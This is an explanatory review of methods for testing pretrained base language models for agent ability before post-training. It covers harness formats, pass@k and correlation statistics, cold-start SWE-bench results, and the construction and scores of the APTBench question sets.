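# Testing pretrained base models for agent ability before post-training

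## Base models, agents and the ways to test each

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools to work through a task, by further training called post-training. Agent benchmarks are designed for models that have been post-trained, so developers cannot easily tell which base model will make the better agent while they are still choosing its training data or comparing saved states of it (checkpoints). Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) introduced *APTBench*, which they call the first benchmark for this purpose, with questions taken from records of agents at work. Other researchers have since measured the probability that a base model assigns to the correct step, had base models attempt whole tasks presented as text to continue, or tested them after brief fine-tuning.

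### From raw text to assistant

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text x₁, x₂, … training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

where the sum runs over all positions in the text. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that in fact followed. Nothing in it rewards doing what a text asks for. A base model that reads "Please fix this bug" may well go on with a second bug report, because bug reports often come in lists.

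The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, which most developers keep private, so the usual training stages can be seen in detail in its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that produce the base model. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, academic PDFs and code. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens of selected material, rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The last stage uses a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents and extends the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

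Post-training starts from the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example responses. The loss is still next-token prediction, but it usually covers only the response. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a reward, for instance from a program that checks the answer, makes successful attempts more likely. These stages use far less data than pretraining. For the earlier OLMo 2 32B, *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion of new mid-training data and 1.6 billion for all of post-training, so post-training accounts for roughly one token in 2,900.

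The term "mid-training" is new. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, reportedly, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and finds no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data and is shorter than pretraining but longer than post-training. Many papers treat it as the late part of pretraining and call the resulting model a base model.

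### How "base" a base model is

*Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, defines a base model as one with pretraining only and describes mid-training data as unlabelled text, typically from one domain. That description no longer matches what developers put into the data.

About 6% of the Olmo 3 mid-training mix is instruction data (requests paired with good responses), and about 8% is thinking traces, in which a model reasons its way to an answer. Ettinger and colleagues trained on an intermediate version of the mix with and without these two parts, keeping the number of tokens the same. Including both raised the average score on their base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

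In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the video platform Bilibili ran a cleaner experiment. They continued training one checkpoint of a 1.9-billion-parameter model in two ways, which differed only in whether 7% of the data was instruction data. Adding instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many school and university subjects, from 43.75 to 51.21. It also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 12.81 to 28.89. The improvement was not general, since the score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the natural ending of a passage, fell from 63.21 to 57.80. Both resulting models would pass as base models. A comparison of base models from different companies may therefore partly measure how much instruction data each was trained on, and companies rarely publish that figure.

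Developers now also include agent data in training before fine-tuning. In January 2026 *daVinci-Dev* (2026) called mid-training on agent behaviour "critically underexplored", although *Youtu-LLM* (2025) had already used 340 billion tokens for it. The October 2026 recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) includes 39.4 billion tokens of trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents' runs. An early snapshot of that collection held 859,176 trajectories. About 17% contained a single turn by the model and about 14% contained more than fifty, so this recipe trains a base model on many long agent sessions before any fine-tuning.

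A base model usually still differs from a chat model in format. Chat models rely on special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. When Ettinger and colleagues left these tokens in mid-training data, the model kept emitting them in its answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. They removed the chat format and separated the messages with blank lines.

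### Agents and their harnesses

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a plan and then an action, such as a web search or a shell command. A program carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to plan again. This program is called the harness, or in some papers the scaffold. It also presents the task, checks the model's output for a valid action, and determines when the run ends. SWE-agent and OpenHands are harnesses for work on code repositories, and Terminus-2 is one for the command line.

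Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, write a trajectory of K steps as

T = {(S₁, R₁), …, (S_K, R_K)},

where S_k is the model's reasoning and tool call at step k, and R_k is the reply from the tool or environment. At step k the model has in front of it the task and all earlier pairs. A prefix is the opening part of such a record, which a researcher can hand to another model to continue from.

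Four benchmarks recur in this literature. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from public Python repositories. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and the repository's tests check whether its change works. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line on jobs such as building software or configuring a server, and tests check the machine's final state. BrowseComp tests web research with questions whose answers are short but hard to find. BrowseComp-Plus uses questions of this kind but has the agent search a fixed collection of documents, so changes to the live web don't affect scores.

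Report-writing tasks are harder to score. In DeepResearch Bench, the agent writes a long report on an expert-level question, and no test can determine whether the report is correct. Instead, a language model grades qualities such as comprehensiveness and readability. This model is a grader, whereas a verifier is a program or set of tests that decides success, as in SWE-bench Verified.

### One bug in two formats

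Take an invented bug. A Python function called parse_port turns text into a port number, and parse_port("8080 ") fails because of the trailing space. A competent agent searches the repository for the function, reads the file, runs the failing test, adds a call to .strip(), which removes surrounding spaces, and submits. A chat agent receives something like this:

```
Instructions: You are a software engineer working in a repository.
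   Reply with exactly one tool call, in JSON.
   Call submit when the work is done.
Tools: bash(command), submit()
Request: parse_port("8080 ") raises ValueError. Make the failing test pass.
```

Special tokens separate the instructions from the request and mark the start of the model's turn. The model has to respond in its own role and in the prescribed format, for instance with `{"tool": "bash", "command": "grep -rn 'def parse_port' ."}`. The harness runs the command and sends the output back as a new message.

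The same task can also stand as a plain log that breaks off in the middle:

```
Task: parse_port("8080 ") raises ValueError. Make the failing test pass.

Thought: Find where the function is defined.
Command: grep -rn "def parse_port" .
Output: ./net/config.py:12:def parse_port(text):

Thought: Read the function.
Command: sed -n '12,15p' net/config.py
Output:
def parse_port(text):
    if not text.isdigit():
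        raise ValueError("not a port: " + repr(text))
    return int(text)

Thought: Run the failing test.
Command: pytest tests/test_config.py -k trailing_space
Output: 1 failed. ValueError: not a port: '8080 '

Thought:
```

Here the model only has to continue the text. In a good continuation, it notes that `isdigit()` rejects the space and gives a command that inserts `text = text.strip()` above the check. A harness can stop the model after that command, run it, append the real output and let the model write the next thought. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) run base models this way in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, using their own log format.

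### Scoring a model that only continues text

Since a base model may ignore a bare request, evaluators usually give it a few-shot prompt, which puts a few solved examples before the real question so that the model follows their pattern. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses such prompts because base models cannot solve certain complex tasks without examples. Most APTBench tasks include three examples.

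In a multiple-choice test, the model doesn't need to write anything. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. Another method scores the text of each option instead of its letter. The two methods can give different results. On some of their tests, Li and colleagues used both and reported the higher score, which matters when comparing their figures with other results.

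In a text completion task, the model writes a short piece of text, such as the next shell command. Exact match gives credit only if the output equals the reference answer. In the example above, a model that runs the whole of tests/test_config.py scores zero, even though the command is sensible, because the reference command selects one test. ROUGE gives partial credit for the words and word sequences that an answer shares with the reference. *APTBench*, by Qin and colleagues, relies mainly on exact match for commands, where one wrong argument can break the call, and reports both measures for research answers, where wording may vary.

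Likelihood scoring measures the probability a model assigns to a reference text, perhaps the log of a successful agent, instead of having the model generate an answer. The score is often given in bits per byte, where lower means more probable. This method takes little compute and registers small improvements long before a model can produce a correct answer. But the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, since every earlier step in the log comes from a competent agent.

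Sampling is the direct alternative. The model writes, and a verifier checks the result. Because the model chooses its tokens partly at random, evaluators run each task several times and report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that c out of n runs on a task succeed. The unbiased estimate for that task, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for code generation, is

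pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only failures. With n = 8 and c = 2, pass@1 is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. For k = 4 there are C(8, 4) = 70 possible groups, of which C(6, 4) = 15 contain no success, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68. It treats the measured success rate as the true one, and on average it comes out too low. The final score is the mean over all tasks.

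These numbers can't be compared directly with a finished agent's score. A tuned model has seen far more examples of the kind of task being tested than fit in a few-shot prompt, so *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* looks at the correlation between base and tuned scores instead of the difference. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's ρ does the same for the models' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever two tests put the models in the same order, even if the gaps between scores differ.

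### What an early test is for

Mistakes in a base model can waste a lot of compute and time. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that developing the base model took over 90% of their total compute, and that pretraining, mid-training and long-context training took about 47 of the 56 days spent on their first 32-billion-parameter thinking model. A test that works early can help developers choose the data mixture while they can still change it. To choose the Olmo 3 pretraining data, Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture, and used the scores to predict the best mixture. To test a candidate dataset for mid-training, they trained on 5 billion tokens of it together with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a run on web text alone. Their tests for these decisions cover mathematics, code and several kinds of question answering,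 but no agent tasks, so they would not have shown the benefit of a dataset that helped only agents.

The other decision is which checkpoint to post-train. A long training run produces dozens of checkpoints, and the last may not be the best starting point for an agent. Developers have begun to track measures of agent ability during training to inform both decisions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), for example, tracks bits per byte on held-out agent trajectories and uses separate tests of component skills to guide data selection.

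Demand for such measures grew once developers started to train base models specifically for agent work. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Su and colleagues argue that a general base model has too much to learn in ordinary post-training, because it must learn how to act as an agent and how to imitate expert demonstrations at the same time. They added a stage between pre-training and post-training, called agentic continual pre-training. Starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they trained on about 200 billion tokens of agent and reasoning data with a context of 32,000 tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality agent data with a context of 128,000, before applying SFT. The resulting model, AgentFounder-30B, scored 39.9% on the English BrowseComp, compared with 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best open model in their comparison, and 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep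 Research.

A more informative comparison for base models comes from Su and colleagues, who fine-tuned the original Qwen base model and their own on each of three SFT datasets. Their model scored higher on BrowseComp each time, by 4.5, 11.3 and 14.3 points. The original model received no additional training to match the extra tokens theirs had seen, so the gain may come partly from the amount of training as well as from the agent data. The choice of SFT data also mattered. The dataset that gave the original model its lowest BrowseComp score, 24.5%, brought the new model to 38.8%, while another dataset brought the new model to only 31.4%. The comparison required fine-tuning both base models on every dataset and testing the resulting agents on web-search benchmarks.

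## Why agent benchmarks and ordinary pretraining benchmarks both fail

To solve a task in SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix the bug and follow the harness's protocol at every step, and many base models have had little or no training in that protocol. Base models can easily take ordinary pretraining benchmarks such as MMLU, but the scores are a poor guide to which model will make the better agent.

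### What the harness requires

In the chat version of the parse_port task, the fix is one line, and everything else the model must get right is protocol. It has to follow the opening instructions, whereas a base model might continue them with more instructions. It has to treat the chat template's special tokens as the border between the request and its reply, although it may never have seen them in pretraining. Every action has to be exactly one JSON object that names an existing tool and gives arguments the tool accepts. The model has to stop writing after the last bracket so that the harness can run the command. It then has to use the result, so if the test still fails, it should try a different edit rather than repeat the same command. Finally, it has to call submit, but only after it has changed something.

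In end-to-end runs, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that base models failed at using feedback and at submitting, even in a format chosen to suit them. Some models submitted before editing any source files, and others kept repeating the same action. Results also depended heavily on the format. The base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4.33% of a sample of 100 tasks when the whole interaction was in JSON, compared with 33% in the best of the four formats they tried.

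Small failures of this kind compound over a run. If each call is valid with probability v and a run needs n calls, all of them are valid with probability vⁿ. With ten calls, all are valid in 11% of runs if v is 80% and in 74% if v is 97%. With thirty calls, the figures are 0.1% and 40%. These figures are only illustrative, since they assume that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from any of them. Many harnesses return an error message and let the model try again, which helps. But the malformed call stays in the context, where a model that continues patterns may copy it.

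The two rates are close to real ones. In a 30-billion-parameter model that Qin and colleagues trained, 79.78% of tool calls were valid after general pretraining. After further training on question-answering and instruction data, but no agent trajectories, 97.06% were valid. Even then, only 36.33% of runs produced a change that could be applied to the code, and only 10.15% solved the task. Valid calls are necessary but not sufficient for solving the task, so an agent benchmark score mixes at least two abilities that develop at different times.

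### Six base models from a cold start

In *Before They Can Solve*, a paper from NVIDIA, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, starting each from the task statement alone. They compared the results with the scores of the post-trained versions.

| Base model | Base score, cold start (%) | Post-trained score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 80.6 |
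| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 0.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.0 | 38.8 |

Five of the six base models solved no tasks. After post-training, the best and worst of those five are 41.8 points apart, a difference that their identical base scores could not predict. Every model that can't yet complete a task scores zero, however close it is to succeeding. A model that finds the bug and works out the correct fix but writes it in the wrong format gets the same score as one that produces nonsense from the first line.

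The six models form fifteen pairs, ten of which are ties because both models scored zero. The other five pairs all involve Qwen, which the test correctly ranks above Nemotron-Super and Nemotron-Nano but wrongly ranks above Nemotron-Ultra and both DeepSeek models. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.13, so a developer who chose by the cold-start score would have done no better than by choosing at random, and would have missed the three models that turned out strongest.

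It is unclear why only Qwen scored well above zero. Yu and colleagues think familiarity with text in agent format is a more plausible reason than coding ability. Their explanation fits what developers now include in mid-training, but they did not test it. If they are right, the 20.2% mostly reflects the kind of text Qwen was trained on, and another developer could get a similar score by adding agent logs to the training data without making the model any better at fixing bugs.

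Yu and colleagues doubt that sampling more often and reporting pass@k, a common remedy for low scores, would help here. In their experience, base models typically stay at zero even for very large k, although their cold-start results give only pass@1. A zero can also come from a fault in the test setup. In another of their experiments, an overloaded model server returned nothing for some requests, and the program recorded these as ordinary failed attempts. One model scored zero during the overload and 34.7% when they ran it again.

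None of this proves that base models cannot work as agents. *APTBench* (Qin et al., 2025) called end-to-end evaluation of base models "not feasible". A year later, several of the same researchers raised every base model they tried above floor-level scores by changing the format and supplying the first few steps. The cold-start result applies to base models run in a harness that was not designed for them.

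### A model that writes everyone's lines

Yu and colleagues tried prompts for connecting base models to a harness, and the results show in detail how the models go wrong. A small program turned the session so far into a plain transcript with speaker labels, ended it with the header "Assistant (tool call):", let the base model continue the text, and converted the continuation into a tool call for the harness. The transcript began with steps from a successful run by a strong agent, so it usually contained several correct calls to imitate.

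Given only the header as a cue, one base model continued it with prose and took no action in 47.9% of its outputs. In 56% of those, or about 27% of all outputs, it went on to fabricate a tool result or a new user turn.

A text predictor is behaving correctly when it writes the tool's output itself. The log of an agent session contains both the agent's commands and the tool's replies, and a model with a low loss on such logs has learned to produce both. After a command that runs a test, the most probable next text is the test's output, and after a fix that output is quite likely to be "1 passed". Pretraining doesn't teach the base model to stop after the command, because the output comes next in the log and the convention that a harness should supply it is outside the text. SFT usually changes this by training the model only on the responses, each of which ends where the model should hand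 over to the harness.

In a live run, the invented line can lead the model to submit a broken fix. In the parse_port example, the model might add the call to .strip() in the wrong function, then write the test command and a passing result in a single output. If the harness accepts the whole output, the context now contains false evidence that the bug is fixed, and the sensible continuation is to submit. A harness can guard against this by cutting the output at the label of the next speaker, but the output must still contain a usable command before the cut.

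Telling the model what to do did not solve the formatting problem. Yu and colleagues added a line stating that the investigation was complete and asking for exactly one action that edits the source code. Without such a line, base models tended to keep exploring or to write a script that reproduced the bug. Of the outputs that still contained no readable action, 79% repeated the line as another instruction. Repetition is common in text, so a model that has just read a line with a given label gives a fair probability to another like it. When the line came after the header instead of before it, only 12% of outputs contained an action that the program could parse.

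Having the model write a short plan before acting didn't help either. The share of parseable actions fell from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more transcript to continue. Post-trained models often benefit from planning before they act, so experience with finished agents would mislead someone testing base models on this point.

Writing the beginning of the action for the model worked best. The prompt then ended inside an open JSON structure, where ordinary prose would break the syntax. On eight starting points, with 48 outputs per condition, this raised the share of parseable actions from 27% to 50% and the share of outputs that edited the repository from 10% to 27%. Even at 50%, by the arithmetic above, ten calls would all be valid in only about one run in a thousand.

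With a limit of 512 tokens, 95% of outputs hit the limit and broke off in the middle of a command. Doubling the limit raised the parse rate from 68% to 80%. A limit chosen for chat models, which normally end their turns themselves, may cut a base model off just before it completes a correct command. Some harnesses also hide formatting failures. The agent program that Yu and colleagues used treats an empty action as a sign that the work is finished, so a formatting failure is recorded as a failed repair unless the connecting program raises an explicit error.

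### Exams that base models can take

Developers have long avoided these difficulties by giving base models short questions with a few-shot prompt. The prompt usually contains five solved examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, according to *Lecture 12* of the RLHF Book's online course on post-training. The method suits questions with short answers. A solved GSM8K example takes a few lines, but a solved SWE-bench Verified example is a whole agent session.

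In *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues examined whether general benchmarks predict agent performance. They collected published results for a dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5 and several Qwen3 models, and compared each base version's score on general benchmarks with the post-trained version's score on agent benchmarks. Six models had base versions that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points.

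The comparison also covered GSM8K and EvalPlus, which adds stricter tests to two sets of short programming problems. Qin and colleagues report a low Pearson correlation with SWE-bench Verified in each case, and a high p-value, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a correlation at least this strong if the two scores were unrelated. With so few models, a high p-value doesn't rule out a relation.

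The analysis also covered two other general benchmarks and three more agent tests, Terminal-Bench and two sets of customer service tasks. Most of the correlations were negative. Individual models also ranked differently on general benchmarks and agent tests. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92, yet the three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3 did poorly on EvalPlus but very well on customer service. Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest MMLU score, but on Terminal-Bench it trailed many models with lower MMLU scores.

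Qin and colleagues attribute this to the difference between answering one question and acting over many turns on feedback. That is likely part of it, but there is also a statistical cause. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while on SWE-bench Verified they ranged from about 20 to over 60. When scores on one test bunch together like this, its correlation with anything else shrinks. Suppose two tests correlate at r across all models, and a researcher looks only at a group whose spread on the first test (its standard deviation) is a fraction u of the full spread. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the group is

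r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, r′ is about 0.38. A test can therefore measure ability well across models of all sizes and still be of little use for choosing among a few strong candidates.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the findings of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. Epoch calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found them high enough to justify a single index of capability. But it compared a much broader set of models, and it related scores of the same model on two tests. A developer is comparing candidates that are close together, and has the harder task of predicting the score of a model that does not yet exist.

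Bunching pulls a correlation towards zero but can't make it negative, so the negative correlations in *APTBench* must have another cause, perhaps just the small number of models and the different post-training each received.

Comparing checkpoints of a single model removes the differences between companies. Qin and colleagues did this in 2026 with their own 30-billion-parameter model, using their end-to-end score to measure agent ability. For each of four training stages, they compared the checkpoint two-thirds of the way through with the one at the end. In three stages, the end-to-end score rose by 2.23, 4.35 and 1.10 points, while the average of their conventional benchmarks changed by 0.25, 0.09 and −0.13. In the stage with instruction data, the conventional average rose by 2.31 points and the end-to-end score by only 0.73. A developer relying on the conventional average would have judged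 that stage by far the most productive and seen almost no progress in the other three.

The researchers compared the benchmark average with their own test of base models rather than with agents' performance after post-training, so the comparison shows only that the two measures respond to different things. The average can also hide a useful component, because it combines knowledge and mathematics tests with several coding tests, and some coding tests track later agent scores.

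### Short coding tests

Yu and colleagues checked whether a coding exam is a good early test for coding agents, using ten base models and the scores of their post-trained versions. The table gives Spearman's ρ for six measures.

| Test | What the model does | ρ with SWE-bench Verified | ρ with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writes a short function from a description | −0.394 | −0.571 |
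| MBPP | Writes a short program from a description | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval-I | Finds an input that gives a stated output | 0.394 | 0.201 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves competition problems | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicts what a program will return | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench XFirst | Completes a line using code from other files | 0.830 | 0.505 |

HumanEval, for years the best-known coding test for language models, ranks these ten models in closer to the reverse order. This doesn't show that practice at writing functions makes a worse agent, because with only ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the last two tests exceed that for SWE-bench Verified.

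Yu and colleagues give score compression as one reason for the weak results. The ten base models all scored between 67.2 and 86.0 on MBPP, while the post-trained versions ranged from 38.8 to 80.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Compression disturbs a ranking only when the scores are also noisy. A model that solves 80% of questions in the long run has a standard error of about 2.8 points on a 200-question test. If a second model solves 82%, and each takes its own random set of 200 questions, the weaker model scores higher about three times in ten.

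But compression can't be the main difference between these tests, because RepoBench XFirst gave the best ranking of the six even though the ten models fell between 73.2 and 82.8, a range about half as wide as on MBPP. The task itself seems to matter more. A model can write a HumanEval function from the description in the prompt alone, but RepoBench requires it to use definitions from elsewhere in a repository, and CRUXEval-O requires it to follow what code does when it runs. People fixing issues in unfamiliar projects do both constantly. Yu and colleagues make this argument for CRUXEval-O, which is also the best of the six by Pearson's r, at 0.814 against 0.690 for RepoBench.

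They warn against concluding that short coding tests measure nothing. In their view, CRUXEval-O and RepoBench XFirst carry real signal, and a developer who has no agent trajectories for building a better test should consult them. They add that the comparison is uncontrolled, because every company post-trained its model in its own way. The harder problem for a developer is that nothing showed beforehand that these two tests would predict agent ability better than the others. Picking the best of six after seeing the results also tends to overstate how well it will do next time. The last column of the table gives some idea of this risk. For agents that work at the command line, the correlation for RepoBench XFirst drops from 0.830 to 0.505, slightly below that for CRUXEval-O.

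## Software engineering tasks turned into questions

A developer can build a short test from agent work itself, rather than rely on an existing coding exam to resemble it. *APTBench*, released in October 2025 by Qin and colleagues at Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, takes this approach. They write that base models "struggle with complex instructions and multi-turn tasks", but each decision in the record of a successful run can become a question that a base model answers by continuing text.

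They also want to test early because they think changing a model's core abilities after pretraining is extremely expensive and often works poorly. A developer can use static questions without a harness or a live repository, and can rebuild the set from newer repositories if the old questions leak into training data.

### Cutting a run into questions

The questions are generally built from runs that solved their task. The model sees the task and the first T steps of a run, and must give step T+1. Qin and colleagues sort the questions by the ability they test. Planning covers both the overall plan and the choice of the next step. Action means carrying out a step, for instance with a correct command. "Atomic abilities" are skills specific to one kind of task, such as locating a bug. The model writes the answer itself when it is short and definite, but chooses from a list when several answers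 could be right, as with most plans. The recorded answer should be the best option on the list. The wrong options are often copies of it with errors introduced, and human reviewers check the questions.

The method treats the recorded step as the correct one. But even successful agents take some steps that contribute nothing, and at many points another step would have worked just as well.

The software engineering half of the benchmark has 3,727 questions about two tasks, setting up a repository and fixing an issue. Only 484 (13%) come from logs of agents at work, and the rest come from installation guides, discussion threads and patches. Qin and colleagues count an installation guide as the trajectory of a human who follows it, which is reasonable, but such a guide contains no failed commands or command output.

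### Setting up a repository

For the setup questions, Qin and colleagues collected 489 repositories that accompany papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2024, ICLR 2025 and ICML 2025. They chose recent repositories to reduce the chance that these had appeared in a model's pretraining data. They used a language model to extract a numbered plan, with the commands for each step, from each repository's README file, where developers explain how to install and run the code.

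In a setup-plan question, the model sees the repository's folder structure and the import statements in its files, and must pick the right plan. Qin and colleagues had a language model create the wrong plans from the right one by putting a step before another that it depends on, leaving out an essential step, or adding a harmful one. The prompt asks for two or three wrong plans of each kind.

Distractors made this way can reveal the answer. Each is an edited copy of the correct plan, so the correct plan tends to resemble the other options more than they resemble one another. A plan that runs a program before installing it also looks wrong in any repository. A model might therefore score well without using the information about the repository. Testing it on the options alone would show how well it can do this.

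A setup-command question gives the model the plan and the commands so far, and the model writes the next command. Qin and colleagues dropped commands longer than 20 tokens because base models' output is unstable.

The setup-error questions come from GitHub issues, the threads in which users report problems. Qin and colleagues kept 640 closed issues that had more than three replies, at least one of them liked. Of these, 147 were about setup. A language model judged whether each thread had solved the problem and summarised the most upvoted reply as a plan. The wrong options again have steps that are out of order, missing or added.

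### Fixing an issue

The questions on issue fixing draw on two public sources. SWE-smith supplies successful agent runs, in which each step has a thought and an action. SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench issues, supplies patches by human developers.

For a next-plan question, the model reads a run up to some step and picks the thought that came next. The wrong options are thoughts from later in the same run. In Qin and colleagues' example, the right choice is to rerun the script that reproduces the bug, and one wrong choice is to look for other tests that the changes might affect. These wrong options are harder to rule out than damaged plans because they come from a competent agent on the same task, and they may also be sensible next steps. For a next-command question, the model reads the same kind of log and writes the next tool call itself, which may use a shell, a file editor or the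 submit command.

The bug-location questions show the issue and the faulty file. The right answer is the stretch of code the human patch changed, and the three wrong answers are stretches that overlap it. For the fix-patch questions, Qin and colleagues had several language models write patches, ran them, and kept the ones that failed as distractors. For the test-patch questions, they did the same with tests that were supposed to reproduce the bug but didn't. In both cases the right answer is the human-written version and the distractors come from language models, which gives a model another possible shortcut.

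### What the base model reads

Below is the form of the fix-patch prompt, filled in with the parse_port bug and without the three solved examples that come before it.

```
Request: Select the correct fix patch to the issue.
Issue: parse_port("8080 ") raises ValueError.
Choices:
(A) Above the check, add: text = text.lstrip()
(B) Above the check, add: text.strip()
(C) Above the check, add: text = text.strip()
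(D) Change the last line to: return int(text.strip())
The correct patch to the issue is (
```

In each solved example, a letter and a closing bracket follow the open bracket, so a model that continues the pattern will produce a letter. The only correct answer is C. Option A removes spaces only from the left, option B computes the cleaned text but doesn't store it, and option D cleans the text after the check has already rejected it. A real question of this type shows whole patches instead of one-line descriptions.

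The same invented repository can illustrate all eight types. Qin and colleagues give a single length range, in tokens, for the last three types in the table.

| Question type | Questions | Length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup plan | 437 | 16–32K | Create an environment, install the package, run the tests | Run the tests, create an environment, install the package |
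| Setup command | 1,084 | under 4K | `pip install -e .` | `pip install .` |
| Setup error | 147 | 4–16K | Install the missing pytest, then rerun the tests | Rerun the tests, then install pytest |
| Next plan | 243 | 32–128K | Read the function | Run the failing test |
| Next command | 241 | 32–128K | `sed -n '12,15p' net/config.py` | `cat net/config.py` |
| Bug location | 283 | 4–64K | Lines 12–13 | Lines 13–15 |
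| Fix patch | 232 | 4–64K | `text = text.strip()` above the check | `text.strip()` above the check |
| Test patch | 1,060 | 4–64K | Check that `parse_port("8080 ")` returns 8080 | Check that `parse_port("8080")` returns 8080 |

The test in the wrong answer is well made, but it also passes before the fix, so it doesn't reproduce the bug. Some of the other wrong answers wouldn't harm a working agent. For example, running the failing test before reading the function is a normal way to begin, and `cat net/config.py` prints the whole file, including the function, but scores zero under exact match. The multiple-choice question types are scored by accuracy.

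The formats also leave out much of what an agent does. As in likelihood scoring, a model never has to recover from its own mistakes, and it can recognise a good patch even if it can't write one.

### Scores, and where they stop carrying information

Qin and colleagues tested fourteen base models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. They always took each model's most probable next token to minimise randomness. The table shows results in per cent for nine of the models on six of the eight question types. The average covers all eight.

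| Base model | Setup plan | Setup error | Next plan | Next command | Fix patch | Test patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.47 | 17.01 | 27.16 | 17.84 | 25.43 | 25.19 | 24.27 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 27.92 | 17.01 | 32.51 | 22.41 | 29.31 | 21.42 | 24.34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.85 | 61.90 | 41.98 | 22.82 | 25.86 | 25.00 | 38.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.43 | 61.22 | 52.67 | 27.80 | 25.43 | 28.68 | 41.62 |
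| Llama4-Scout (109B) | 56.98 | 31.97 | 50.62 | 28.63 | 24.14 | 25.38 | 34.86 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 70.71 | 70.07 | 39.92 | 26.97 | 32.33 | 26.32 | 41.85 |
| GLM-4.5 (355B) | 78.49 | 74.15 | 33.74 | 0.00 | 37.07 | 29.06 | 40.27 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.24 | 83.67 | 60.91 | 28.22 | 34.91 | 29.15 | 49.93 |
| Kimi K2 (1T) | 83.98 | 85.71 | 52.26 | 30.29 | 65.95 | 28.02 | 52.56 |

Base models' scores differ widely on these questions, unlike in cold-start runs. The averages range from 22.73 for Llama3.2-3B to 52.56 for Kimi K2, and Qin and colleagues report that they correlate strongly with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. But the average gives all eight question types equal weight, regardless of how many questions each contains, so one setup-error question counts as much as seven test-patch questions. Kimi K2 leads Seed-OSS-36B, a much smaller model from ByteDance, only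 because of the fix-patch questions. Without them, Seed-OSS would lead by 52.1 to 50.6.

The test-patch column barely separates the models. All fourteen score between 21.42% and 29.15%, with a mean of 26.0%. Qin and colleagues do not state how many options these questions have, but the scores are what guessing among four would produce. On 1,060 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and nine of the fourteen models fall within two standard errors of 25%. The other five scores may not reflect real ability either, because a base model that prefers one letter will land above or below 25% if the right answers are spread unevenly over the letters. Only a few models are further above 25% than SmolLM3-3B is below it. Models also tend to get questions about the same issue right or wrong together, so the true uncertainty is larger than the standard error suggests.

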